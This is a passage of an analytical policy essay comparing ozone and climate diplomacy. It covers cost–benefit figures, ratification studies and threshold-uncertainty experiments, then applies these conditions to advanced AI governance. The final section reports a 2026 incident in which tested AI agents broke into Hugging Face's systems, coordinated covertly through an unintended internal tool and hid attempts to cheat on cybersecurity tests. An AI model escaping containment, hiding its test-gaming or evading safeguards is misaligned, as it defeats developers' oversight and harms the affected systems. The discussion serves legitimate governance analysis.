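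Sprinz and Vaahtoranta acknowledge that two states did not fit their predictions on ozone. West Germany was a dragger and the United States an intermediate by their figures, but both supported large CFC cuts by the end of the talks.

The label never suited West Germany well, since it had asked its European partners as early as 1978 to cut aerosol use. Its costs of phasing out CFCs were also falling. In 1990 it announced that it would phase them out by 1995, after its government concluded that substitutes for nearly all uses were close to commercial production. A cost estimate from the mid-1980s would have been out of date within five years.

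The American case shows the problem with comparing countries only with one another. American costs were high compared with other countries' costs, but they were tiny compared with the expected savings. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that CFC controls were worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that meeting the Montreal targets would cost the country about $21 billion and that doing so alone would save it about $1.4 trillion, mostly through fewer deaths from skin cancer. On those figures, the threshold *c*/*b* is only about 0.015, so a government that saw even a 2% chance that the danger was real should have acted.

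The $1.4 trillion estimate also depended on scientific forecasts of ozone loss and on the value officials put on lives far in the future. An analyst who uses it to measure American interests is therefore also counting the effect of the science.

### Were the first CFC cuts voluntary?

The theory predicts positions, but a government can support a treaty that requires nothing new of it. *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (Murdoch and Sandler 1997) tested whether countries' CFC cuts in the late 1980s were what each would have made for its own benefit, taking other countries' cuts as given, an outcome economists call a Nash equilibrium. In the simplest model, countries with the same preferences contribute nothing below a certain income, and above it their contributions rise in a straight line with income. After allowing for differences in preferences, Murdoch and Sandler found a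 nearly straight line and concluded that the cuts were consistent with governments acting separately. *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, an earlier paper by Sandler and Murdoch, had reported that income and two measures of preference explained most of the variation in the cuts.

Cooperation can also produce a straight-line relationship between income and cuts in CFC use. Suppose three countries have incomes of 100, 200 and 400 and use 10, 20 and 40 units of CFCs. If a treaty makes each of them halve its use, they cut 5, 10 and 20 units, in proportion to their incomes. The Montreal Protocol's limits did not apply for most of the late 1980s, but firms that expected them had reason to start cutting early.

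The emissions data are also disputed. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, showed that many of the figures were imputed (estimated because there was no direct report). These estimates showed larger cuts than countries themselves reported to UNEP, and Wagner thought the estimation method might have created the link with income. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that policymakers at the time could respond only to the information they had, which was this dataset. That is a reasonable defence of using the dataset to represent what governments believed about one another's cuts, but a poor defence of using it to measure the cuts themselves.

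Other economists disagree with the conclusion. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the CFC emissions expected with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had an effect. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate*, studied decisions to ratify it and rejected free-riding as a motive. If governments had been free-riding, one country's ratification should have made others less likely to ratify. But countries outside the treaty faced trade restrictions, so a government could have joined for commercial reasons and still wanted other countries to make most of the emissions cuts.

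If Murdoch and Sandler are right, the treaty deserves less credit for the cuts in CFCs, but the scientific assessments may still have contributed to them. A government that cuts CFCs purely for its own benefit must first believe that CFCs are dangerous.

### Ratification and climate pledges

A broader test gives little support to vulnerability as a predictor. Roberts, Parks and Vásquez (2004), in *Who Ratifies Environmental Treaties and Why*, built an index of how far 192 countries had joined 22 major environmental treaties negotiated between 1946 and 1999. Citing Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, they expected more vulnerable countries to join more of them, but vulnerability explained nothing in their final model. A country's dependence on a narrow range of exports, their proxy for a weak position in the world economy, explained nearly 60% of the variation, partly through its effect on political institutions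 and civil society. However, the index combines treaties on very different subjects, and a country may be vulnerable to only some of the harms they address.

On climate, Ian Rowlands estimated vulnerability and abatement costs for 24 countries in a 1995 study that Sprinz and Vaahtoranta describe. He based his vulnerability estimates on the harm expected from sea-level rise and the harm expected to farming, and his cost estimates mostly on earlier studies. Eleven of the 24 behaved as the theory predicted. Because he used three categories, random guesses would have been right for about eight countries.

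Yasuko Kawashima interviewed experts in five industrial countries for a study published in 1997. Those in the Netherlands, Germany, Britain and Japan expressed concern about the effects of climate change, while those in the United States emphasised the cost of cutting emissions. This fits the theory that vulnerability and cost predict states' positions, but she also found that political leaders in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan had pushed for cuts regardless of the cost or the evidence of harm, and that pressure from European partners had influenced Britain.

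*Explaining the Negotiating Positions of Countries Within the Paris Agreement*, an undergraduate thesis (Schuster 2018), applied the theory to 116 countries' first Paris pledges. Schuster measured vulnerability with a University of Notre Dame index and used carbon dioxide emissions per dollar of output to represent abatement costs. He then ranked the pledges by how far they exceeded or fell short of each country's "fair share" of cuts, and divided the ranking into four equal groups, from draggers to pushers.

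The theory predicted the correct group for 37 countries (32%), while random guessing would have got 29 right. Schuster also counts the 42 countries that were one group away, for a total of 68%, and calls this a reasonably good result. But with four ordered groups, random guesses would be correct or one group away about 63% of the time.

Some of the errors may come from Schuster's measures. A fair share depends partly on past emissions, so a rich country could pledge deep cuts and still count as a dragger. China counted as a pusher even though its pledge allowed its total emissions to keep rising until around 2030. Schuster also found that the theory predicted too few pushers, but he had already fixed the number of pushers at 29 by dividing states into equal groups.

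Other researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about vulnerability. Schuster cites Tubi and colleagues (2012) and Bättig and Bernauer (2009), who found that vulnerability did little to explain climate policy or commitments. But in 2020, Vegard Tørstad, Håkon Sælen and Live Standal Bøyum found that more vulnerable and more democratic countries made more ambitious Paris pledges, while countries with larger economies or more income from coal made weaker ones. Public awareness of climate change seemed to matter less than these factors.

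Cost has therefore predicted states' positions somewhat better than vulnerability has, although nobody has measured either well for climate. The country-level damage estimates described earlier might allow better tests, but they depend so heavily on assumptions that two researchers could easily classify the same country differently.

### How West Germany discovered its vulnerability

West Germany's policy on acid rain is the best example of science changing one of the theory's two variables. At a UN conference in 1972, Sweden presented evidence that air pollution travels long distances across borders. Sprinz and Wahl report in *Reversing Course* that Scandinavian warnings had no effect on West German policy, and that in 1979 West Germany and Britain kept binding limits out of the first European treaty on the subject.

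That same year, the German soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich and his colleagues published evidence linking sulphur dioxide to dying forests in West Germany. In November 1981 the magazine *Der Spiegel* ran a three-part series on the subject. In autumn 1982 the government reported damage in 7.7% of the country's forest area, and by June 1983 West Germany supported the 30% sulphur cut it had previously opposed. Under the next sulphur treaty, in 1994, Germany promised a cut of 83% by 2000.

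Falling costs do not explain this reversal, since Sprinz and Wahl say that West Germany's abatement costs had generally been fairly low. If so, under the theory it should have been a bystander in the 1970s, but it was one of the most forceful draggers. Instead, the government changed its belief about the damage. The evidence fell short of proof, and later research continued to attribute the damage to several causes, including drought and frost. The new Green Party was also winning seats at the time, so scientists did not change policy alone.

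Domestic evidence also mattered. West German governments had known for a decade that pollution crossed borders, but acted only after their own officials counted damaged trees in German forests. The British government similarly waited for its own ozone panel before supporting an 85% cut in CFCs.

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta accepted in 2002 that governments respond to their scientifically informed perception of the danger, which can change even when the environment does not. Their theory therefore complements the scientific explanation and suggests where assessments should have the most influence. A new finding of serious harm turns a bystander into a pusher, but a dragger only into an intermediate, because cutting its emissions is still expensive.

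China's record fits this fairly well. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta predicted that China would favour emissions cuts if it came to see its low-lying coast as more vulnerable. But its government refused binding limits even after acknowledging serious risks in 2006, and it did not promise to cut total emissions until clean energy had become much cheaper.

### Separating belief from cost

Adding perception makes the theory more realistic but harder to disprove. If a government changes its position, an analyst can always say that its view of the danger or the cost must have changed. Someone could make the theory fit West Germany by reclassifying it as a vulnerable country with low costs because it ended up supporting CFC cuts, but they would be using the country's position to explain that same position. Interviews carry a similar risk. The American experts Kawashima interviewed stressed the cost of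 cutting emissions, but that may have been either their government's real reason for opposing climate targets or only the easiest objection to defend.

To avoid this, researchers need each government's own estimates of the harm and the cost, written before it changed its position. Cabinet papers and ministry forecasts are the most likely sources. An assessment probably mattered if the estimate of harm rose after it and the position changed while expected costs stayed the same, but probably didn't if expected costs fell and officials' view of the harm did not change. When both changed together, as they did at DuPont in 1986, researchers would have to compare countries that received the scientific findings or the new technology at different times. Someone who does not know the theory's predictions should classify the positions.

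Physical exposure is unlikely to explain why Finland, Norway and Sweden proposed CFC controls in 1983. Their northern location gave them more to lose, but UNEP's papers did not forecast larger ozone losses near the poles until 1986, and governments cannot act on a danger they do not know about.

Better data on individual countries would not explain why governments phased out CFCs but not greenhouse gases. Researchers usually call a country's vulnerability or cost high if it is above the average for that problem, so every problem has some countries in the "high" group, even if it is cheap to solve. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta suggested using the same thresholds for many environmental problems, which would let researchers test whether ozone had more pushers than climate does.

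## Conditions under which shared science changed contributions

Ozone and climate differed in more than vulnerability and abatement cost. Their histories suggest eight conditions that may help shared science change what states contribute: (1) scientists have measured the harm and traced it to a cause; (2) people who doubted the danger helped write the assessment; (3) a state gains from making cuts even if no other state does; (4) affordable substitutes exist; (5) only a few companies make the harmful product; (6) some companies profit from regulation; (7) rich states pay poorer ones to take part; and (8) belief in the danger outlasts a change of government.

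Each mark below applies to the moment when the case was decided, or to late 2026 if it is still open.

| Case and result | Measured, attributed signal | Doubters helped write assessment | Gain from acting alone | Affordable substitutes | Few producers | Firms gain from regulation | Payment for poorer states | Belief outlasts governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987: CFCs halved | Partly met | Met | Met | Partly met | Met | Partly met | Unmet | Partly met |
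| DuPont, 1986–1988: backed controls, then a phase-out | Met | Met | Not applicable | Partly met | Met | Met | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| European Community, 1988–1989: accepted a phase-out | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Met | Met | Not applicable | Met |
| IPCC findings and climate pledges: pledges too small | Met | Met | Unmet | Partly met | Unmet | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
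| Economists' damage estimates: no agreed value | Partly met | Unmet | Unmet | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Unmet |
| United States on climate: repeated reversals | Met | Partly met | Unmet | Partly met | Unmet | Partly met | Not applicable | Unmet |
| China and India on climate: late, cautious pledges | Met | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Unmet | Partly met | Partly met | Met |
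| 1.5°C report: many distant targets, weak near-term cuts | Met | Met | Unmet | Partly met | Unmet | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |

Some of these marks are debatable. The Montreal Protocol gets "unmet" for payments because governments did not create the Multilateral Fund until 1990. It gets only "partly met" for lasting belief because, as Sunstein reports, American delegates said in 1982 that they would not have banned aerosols in 1977 if they had known what they had since learned. After Reagan's election, the belief behind the 1977 law weakened more than the law itself. The Community's mark for gain from acting alone is the least certain, since there seems to be no estimate for Britain or France like the American one.

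### What separates ozone from climate

Ozone and climate differ most clearly in the number of producers. Five chemical firms in four countries dominated CFC production, according to a count by Falkner that Grundmann cites. No such list could be made for greenhouse gases. The two problems also differ fairly clearly in how much a state gains by acting alone, and less clearly in whether some firms expected to profit from regulation.

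A clear, measured signal of environmental damage seems to strengthen a policy that other conditions already favour, but it does not explain why governments did more about ozone than about climate. They agreed to halve CFCs before anyone had shown what caused the ozone hole, but they have not made comparable cuts to greenhouse gases despite accepting for years that people are warming the planet. The signal may still have mattered on ozone, because governments moved from halving CFCs to eliminating them after scientists had explained the hole.

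Including doubters in assessments does not explain the difference between ozone and climate either. Saudi Arabia helps to approve IPCC summaries, and Richard Lindzen sat on the panel that advised George W. Bush in 2001, but neither government changed its policy as a result. China and India show that lasting belief in the risk is not enough on its own to change a state's contribution. The American case suggests that such belief matters more for keeping a contribution than for starting one.

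The substitutes condition is rated "partly met" in every row where it applies, but the degree varies. Existing methods were enough for much of the CFC cut agreed in 1987, while cheap solar power does much less to reduce emissions from steel, cement and farming.

### Conditions that came together

The three ozone rows are closer to one observation than to three, because they concern the same chemicals in the same few years and DuPont's decision helped to produce the treaty. Some of the conditions also cause one another. When there are few producers, each can expect a large share of the market for substitutes, and cheap substitutes increase a country's gain from acting alone. The record therefore cannot show how much each condition contributed.

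Cooperation on ozone had other advantages that the table omits. Parties to the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with outsiders. They could also tighten the limits through adjustments that bound every member. DeSombre writes in *The experience of the Montreal Protocol* that this avoided some of the main difficulties of changing a treaty. Reisinger (2002) adds in *From Montreal to Kyoto* that ozone loss threatened mainly the middle and high latitudes, where most rich countries are, while climate change does disproportionate harm in the tropics. The countries best able to pay for protecting the ozone layer were therefore also the most exposed to its loss.

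Two other cases partly separate these conditions. West Germany reversed its policy on acid rain after its own officials counted damaged trees. The sulphur came from many power stations, so having few producers is not essential, though West Germany's costs were fairly low. The 2016 limits on hydrofluorocarbons cover gases that warm the planet but come from much the same industry as CFCs, so the source of a gas seems to matter more than the kind of harm it does. But this case also combined few producers with substitutes, a fund and an existing treaty.

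### The American cost–benefit figures

Sunstein argues that American self-interest largely explains both the success of the Montreal Protocol and the weakness of the Kyoto Protocol. He takes his ozone figures from a book by the economist Scott Barrett, which gives EPA estimates from the time of the Montreal Protocol. His climate figures come from work William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer published in 2000.

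| Billions of dollars, United States only | Benefit | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, all parties comply | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal limits, United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto Protocol, all parties comply | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto limits, United States alone | about 0 | 325 | −325 |

(The ozone figures are in 1985 dollars and the climate figures in 1990 dollars.)

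The EPA projected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 with a 50% cut in CFCs. If the United States had acted alone, it would mostly have delayed ozone loss. Its action would have reduced the expected loss by 2050 from 15.7% to 10.4%, but the expected loss by 2100 only from 50% to 49%, because other countries' emissions would have kept growing. With the treaty, the expected loss by 2100 was 1.2%. The United States could therefore gain by acting alone, but it still had good reason to want other countries to join.

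The EPA's projections were bleaker than the science UNEP gave the negotiators. In UNEP's August 1986 paper, even the fastest growth in CFC emissions led to only a 10% ozone loss after 70 years. Sunstein acknowledges that the EPA may also have had an interest in making the treaty look worthwhile.

But the analysis did influence the Reagan administration. The president's Council of Economic Advisers calculated that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than CFC controls would cost, by either the industry's estimate or the EPA's. Benedick called this study "a major break" in the dispute. The Senate took a similar view of the costs and benefits. In 1987 it voted 80–2 to ask Reagan to seek a cut of at least 50% in ozone-depleting chemicals and their virtual elimination. Ten years later, it voted 95–0 against a treaty like Kyoto.

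Different discount rates make the ozone and climate figures less comparable. Sunstein notes that the ozone analysis used a relatively low rate, while Nordhaus is known for high ones. The Montreal Protocol's benefits to the United States would exceed its costs at almost any rate. If heavier discounting cut those benefits by 99%, $36 billion would remain, still more than the $21 billion cost. The case for the United States acting alone is weaker, since the same cut would leave only $14 billion.

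Kyoto's result depends more on the assumptions. Nordhaus and Boyer put the American cost at $91 billion if countries could trade emission permits worldwide, and at $852 billion with no effective trading. Stern's discounting raised the carbon price in Nordhaus's model about tenfold. If it raised Kyoto's $12 billion benefit by as much, the benefit would have exceeded the cost with worldwide trading, but not the $325 billion cost that Nordhaus and Boyer thought most likely.

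Kyoto's benefit was small partly because the treaty required so little. Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, since it set no limits for China or India. Several governments had also accepted targets that were easy to meet. Russia promised to keep its emissions at their 1990 level when they had already fallen 30% below it. This supports Sunstein's view that states mostly agree to what suits them, but Kyoto's low benefit doesn't show what a broader treaty would be worth. Sunstein thinks a well-designed one would benefit the world.

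Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, objects that cost–benefit analysis cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change, and that Sunstein underestimates how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion. The second objection fits Sunstein's argument better than Magraw suggests, because having more sources is one reason climate change costs more to address. The first is a serious objection to using cost–benefit figures to choose a policy, but a weaker one to Sunstein's historical claim, which is only that officials thought Kyoto was a bad bargain.

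### Why an uncertain threshold undermines cooperation

The American figures treat damage as rising gradually. If damage jumps when emissions pass a threshold, fear of crossing it might lead states to cooperate even where ordinary self-interest would not. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this with laboratory games in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. They found that people cooperated just as well when they were unsure how bad the loss would be, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold was.

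*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) then tested how precisely people need to know the threshold. In Magdeburg, Germany, 500 students played in groups of ten, with ten groups for each of five versions of the game. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips, which represented emissions cuts, and another €20 that they could lose but not spend. A player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, including the buyer. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15. Players announced non-binding pledges and then made one purchase.

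If the threshold is known to be 150 and the group is about to buy exactly 150 chips, nobody gains by dropping out. A player who drops one expensive chip saves €0.95, its price less the €0.05 it would have paid them, but causes the €15 loss. If the loss is equally likely to be €10 or €20, it is still €15 on average, so the choice is the same.

If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, a group can be safe by buying 200. Dropping one chip from that total raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, an expected loss of €0.15, so a selfish player drops it, and so does everyone else. Yet each player would finish with €30 if they all bought every chip, and with only €16 if nobody bought any.

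In general, the expected loss from dropping a chip is €15 divided by the width of the range. It exceeds the €0.95 saving only if the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips. The results changed sharply at that point:

| Possible threshold | Expected loss from dropping one chip | Groups certain to avoid the €15 loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
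| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the three versions with wider ranges, only one of 30 groups had any chance of avoiding it, and that chance was 7%.

The size of the loss matters, even though uncertainty about it does not. If the loss were €30, the dividing line would move to about 31.6 chips, and the 135–165 version should in theory succeed. *Game Theory and Climate Diplomacy* similarly argues that the game governments play depends on how severe the risks are and how governments perceive them. An assessment could therefore help by locating a threshold more precisely or by showing that crossing it would be worse than people thought.

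Real governments would learn about a threshold gradually. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, gave 240 people in Australia a ten-round game in groups of six. Each player began with $40, could contribute up to $4 a round, and would lose 90% of what remained if the group's contributions fell short of the threshold. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups learned a narrower range. Cooperation increased when that range was $108 to $132, though not reliably enough to prevent disaster, and did not increase when it was $84 to $156.

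Climate science is far from that precision. Barrett and Dannenberg cite a range of 350 to 550 parts per million for the carbon dioxide level at which the polar ice sheets might collapse. On this evidence, estimates of climate thresholds will have to become much narrower before they change what states contribute.

Governments did not need a known threshold to agree on ozone. UNEP's drafters told negotiators in 1986 that they no longer expected a sudden collapse of the ozone layer, and governments still agreed to cut CFCs. Barrett and Dannenberg attribute this to the treaty's trade restrictions. Threshold experiments are also a rough model of governments, because the players are students who all face the same costs and play for a few euros.

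### Relevant, credible and fair

Ronald Mitchell, William Clark and colleagues compared many environmental assessments in *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006) to explain why some change policy and others do not. They concluded that an assessment influences people who see it as relevant to a decision they face, credible in its methods and sources, and fair to their interests and views. Audiences can judge the same report differently, and taking part in the work often matters more to them than reading the result.

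DuPont's model was part of the 1985 ozone assessment, and British ministers adopted the 85% figure from a panel they had appointed. Indian officials, however, had reason to doubt the fairness of foreign assessments after the disputes over rice-field methane and natural sinks.

Improving one of these qualities can weaken another. Line-by-line approval makes an IPCC summary fairer by giving every government a say, but it also lets delegates remove the most useful number from the text. Excluding governments might make the summary clearer but easier for some of them to reject.

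The theory is better at explaining who accepts an assessment than what they do next. Most governments treat the IPCC as credible enough to argue for days over its wording, but their pledges still fall short. The theory can also become circular if researchers treat an assessment's influence as evidence that officials found it credible. To avoid that, they have to find out what officials thought of the assessment before the policy changed.

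### Tame and wicked problems

Grundmann thinks the search for lessons from Montreal is misguided because ozone depletion and climate change are different kinds of problem. He uses Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber's 1973 distinction between tame problems, such as chess puzzles, which have clear and recognizable solutions, and wicked problems, such as crime, which governments can only manage because there is no agreed measure of success.

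Grundmann considers ozone depletion a tame problem because governments could either wait or regulate, success meant returning chlorine to its earlier level, and engineers could work out how to replace the chemicals. He considers climate change a wicked problem because people disagree about what level of warming is safe and about remedies as different as nuclear power, carbon taxes and eating less meat, and more science cannot settle those disagreements.

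Much of what now makes ozone look like a tame problem, including cheap substitutes and an agreed goal of zero, came during or after the negotiations. DeSombre points out that when the treaty process began, nobody had seen CFCs destroy the ozone layer, no substitute was readily apparent, and any substitute was likely to be expensive. There were also more than two options, as the rival Toronto and Community plans of 1985 show.

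DeSombre also thinks ozone was an unusually favourable case, since the chemicals were few, man-made and limited in their uses. These features existed from the start, so they are not an effect of hindsight. The label "tame" covers both these inherited advantages and others that governments helped to create. According to Reisinger, for example, a target of zero for everyone reduced arguments about fairness because no country could demand a larger permanent share.

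Climate policy also has a clearer goal now than when Grundmann wrote, because governments can use net zero to tell when they have stopped adding to warming. They still disagree about how fast to get there and who should pay.

Grundmann suggests dividing climate change into smaller problems, such as steel, cement and electricity, each with its own measure of success. The agreement on hydrofluorocarbons is a good precedent, but it dealt with the part of the problem most like ozone. Steel and cement have many more producers, and cleaner ways of making them often still cost more.

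## Which of these conditions hold for advanced AI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other AI developers. An agent is a program that can carry out a long series of actions without a person directing each one. Governments already had two international assessments of advanced AI by then, so they were a little like the ozone negotiators in 1986, who had a shared account of the science and an alarming discovery. The conditions concerning cost and rivalry are much less favourable.

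| Condition | Advanced AI, late 2026 | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Measured, attributed signal | Partly met | Whether training or poor security caused the breach |
| Doubters helped write assessment | Partly met | Whether the American government would accept any international assessment |
| Gain from acting alone | Partly met | How much ground a state would lose by slowing down |
| Affordable substitutes | Unmet | Whether anyone can build equally capable systems that are reliably safe |
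| Few producers | Met | How quickly others can copy the leaders |
| Firms gain from regulation | Partly met | Whether rules would cost the leaders less than their rivals |
| Payment for poorer states | Unmet | Whether poorer states will be able to build dangerous systems |
| Belief outlasts governments | Partly met | What the next American president will think |

### Was the Hugging Face breach an ozone hole?

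About 1,200 AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. They coordinated through an internal tool not designed for that purpose. They also hid their attempts to cheat on their cybersecurity tests, and some chose to "sacrifice" themselves for the group.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the General Assembly set up in 2025, published a brief on the breach on 21 September. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that allowed it. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that all three had now occurred together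 outside a laboratory.

Some governments responded quickly. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the same day, cites AI systems that had evaded safeguards and entered real-world systems. The leaders asked for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. But The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) reports that the United States and China did not join. Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, was not on the original list either. None of the signatories' countries is home to a leading developer, so their leaders could ask for controls with little harm to their own industries. Many probably already favoured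 more oversight, so their signatures are weak evidence that the breach changed their minds.

The breach is also a weaker signal than the ozone hole was. The hole was the loss of ozone that scientists had warned about, although nobody had expected it in that place or at that speed. The breach did limited damage and ended. It showed some of the behaviour that could lead to a catastrophe, but people can agree on every detail of it and still disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely.

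They also disagree about the cause. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel presented a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery and neglected ordinary corporate liability. The panel calls overlooked security practices the "default interpretation", but it is more worried that current training methods lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Both explanations could be true, since poor security may have allowed the agents to escape and training may have given them a reason to do so.

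Scientists could choose between rival theories of the Antarctic ozone hole because each predicted different chemicals in the air. Better security would prevent further breaches by AI agents whichever explanation of this one is right, so a year without breaches would be weak evidence about the agents' goals.

Suppose two officials each think there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is catastrophically dangerous. The first thinks a breach like this would happen 90% of the time if the danger were real and 30% of the time if it were not. Her estimate should rise to 25%. The second also says 90%, but he thinks careless testing would produce such a breach 85% of the time anyway. His estimate should rise only to about 10.5%. More detail about what the agents did would not bring the two estimates closer together unless it also helped to settle why the agents did it.

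### What the assessments agree on, and who backs them

More than 100 experts contributed to the second International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired and which appeared in February 2026. They found that AI systems were improving quickly at mathematics, programming and working without supervision. They judged that existing systems could not yet escape human control in a lasting way but were getting better at the skills this would require. They left open how likely such an escape was, because experts disagree.

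The UN panel's preliminary report, published in July, also leaves this open. The panel warns that governments that wait for clear evidence may miss their chance to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio said that science currently cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. He was describing a gap in knowledge, much as UNEP's drafters did in 1986 when they admitted that their models could not explain the ozone hole. Bengio led or co-led both assessments, so their agreement is less independent than it looks.

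*Time* reported in February that the United States had declined to support the second International AI Safety Report after supporting the first, while more than 30 other countries and international bodies, including China, had named experts to advise on it. That month the General Assembly approved the UN panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and one other country voting against. A government that opposed the panel can easily cite that opposition as a reason to ignore its findings, though governments that named advisers or voted for the panel may not accept the findings either.

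Britain and West Germany changed their policies only after their own experts confirmed what foreign scientists had told them. If the United States behaves similarly, an American panel might influence it more than the UN's can. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis suggest several complementary assessments with different contributors, because states have different priorities and expertise. Their suggestion would allow for an American panel.

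AI companies have taken some part in scientific assessment. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed drafts of the International AI Safety Report. DuPont did more in 1985, when it ran its own model on the same scenarios as university scientists. No AI company has done anything quite comparable, and the companies hold much of the evidence about how AI systems behave. The 22 leaders asked that independent evaluators get enough access to assess the risks, which suggests that evaluators do not reliably have it now.

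Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) liked the idea of an IPCC for AI, but they expected developers and governments to pressure such a body to give conservative estimates. The body could exclude both groups, as the ozone panels largely exclude governments, but it might then lose some legitimacy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* similarly discusses balancing scientific independence against political support. Tucker and colleagues already find the UN panel too opaque.

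### Forecasts that discounting cannot reconcile

In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, published forecasts from its panel of AI experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions) expected it in 2047. The median estimate was an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

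These dates make the discount rate matter much less for AI than for climate change. If AI did $1 trillion of damage in 2050, it would be worth about $720 billion today at Stern's rate and $280 billion at Nordhaus's. Stern's rate gives a value 2.6 times as high as Nordhaus's, compared with 53 times for damage a century away. Two governments could therefore disagree about discounting and still reach similar conclusions about AI.

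They would probably disagree far more about whether the damage will happen. In 2023 the same institute had 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics discuss the evidence for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much. The study is small and predates the breach, but it is fairly direct evidence that sharing information does not necessarily bring risk beliefs together. In the worked example's terms, a government with a threshold of 0.01 would act on the first estimate but not the second.

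Governments also differ over the benefits they would give up by slowing AI down. Chatham House writes that states "disagree radically" about how important AI will be. It cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI will affect almost 40% of jobs, and economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by only about 0.5% over ten years. A government that believed Acemoglu's estimate would expect to lose little by slowing AI down, but it might also see less need to.

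### Acting alone against a rival

Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* reports that most states are wary of regulating AI aggressively because they fear that innovation will move elsewhere. The problem goes beyond free-riding, because a country that stops developing advanced AI on its own may fall behind in weapons and intelligence as well as in trade, whereas a country that stopped using CFCs did not give its rivals a military advantage.

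The worked example can include this by adding a cost *a*, the ground a country loses to a rival that carries on:

p > (c + a)/b

With *b* = 20 and *c* = 10, the threshold is 0.5 when *a* is zero and 1.25 when *a* is 15. No probability can reach 1.25, so in that case no assessment could persuade a country to stop alone. If both rivals stop and each can verify that the other has, *a* falls back to zero and a country's belief about the risk can again change its decision. Verification therefore has to come before or with persuasion, which was not true of CFCs.

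Some precautions hardly affect a country's position. If better security around AI tests costs 1 and gives a rival nothing, the threshold is 0.05. Hugging Face is an American company, so the American government could protect its own firms by requiring such precautions, whatever China did. A state can gain from acting alone on testing and containment, but probably not from slowing development alone.

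The leaders' call proposes that an international institution convene states when AI systems cross "capability thresholds". Neither assessment identifies the level of capability at which the danger would rise sharply, and the threshold experiments suggest that cooperation is hard to sustain when the threshold is uncertain.

### Few producers and no substitute

Five American companies that develop leading systems, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. A handful of Chinese companies compete with them. The industry is therefore almost as concentrated as the CFC industry, which five chemical firms dominated, and this is the condition that advanced AI meets best. Almost every industry emits greenhouse gases, but very few companies can train a leading model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is therefore right that AI development involves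 more diverse actors than climate governance does only if it counts the many firms that use or adapt AI.

The number may not stay small. Several companies publish their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify a copy. A government cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas it could close a CFC factory.

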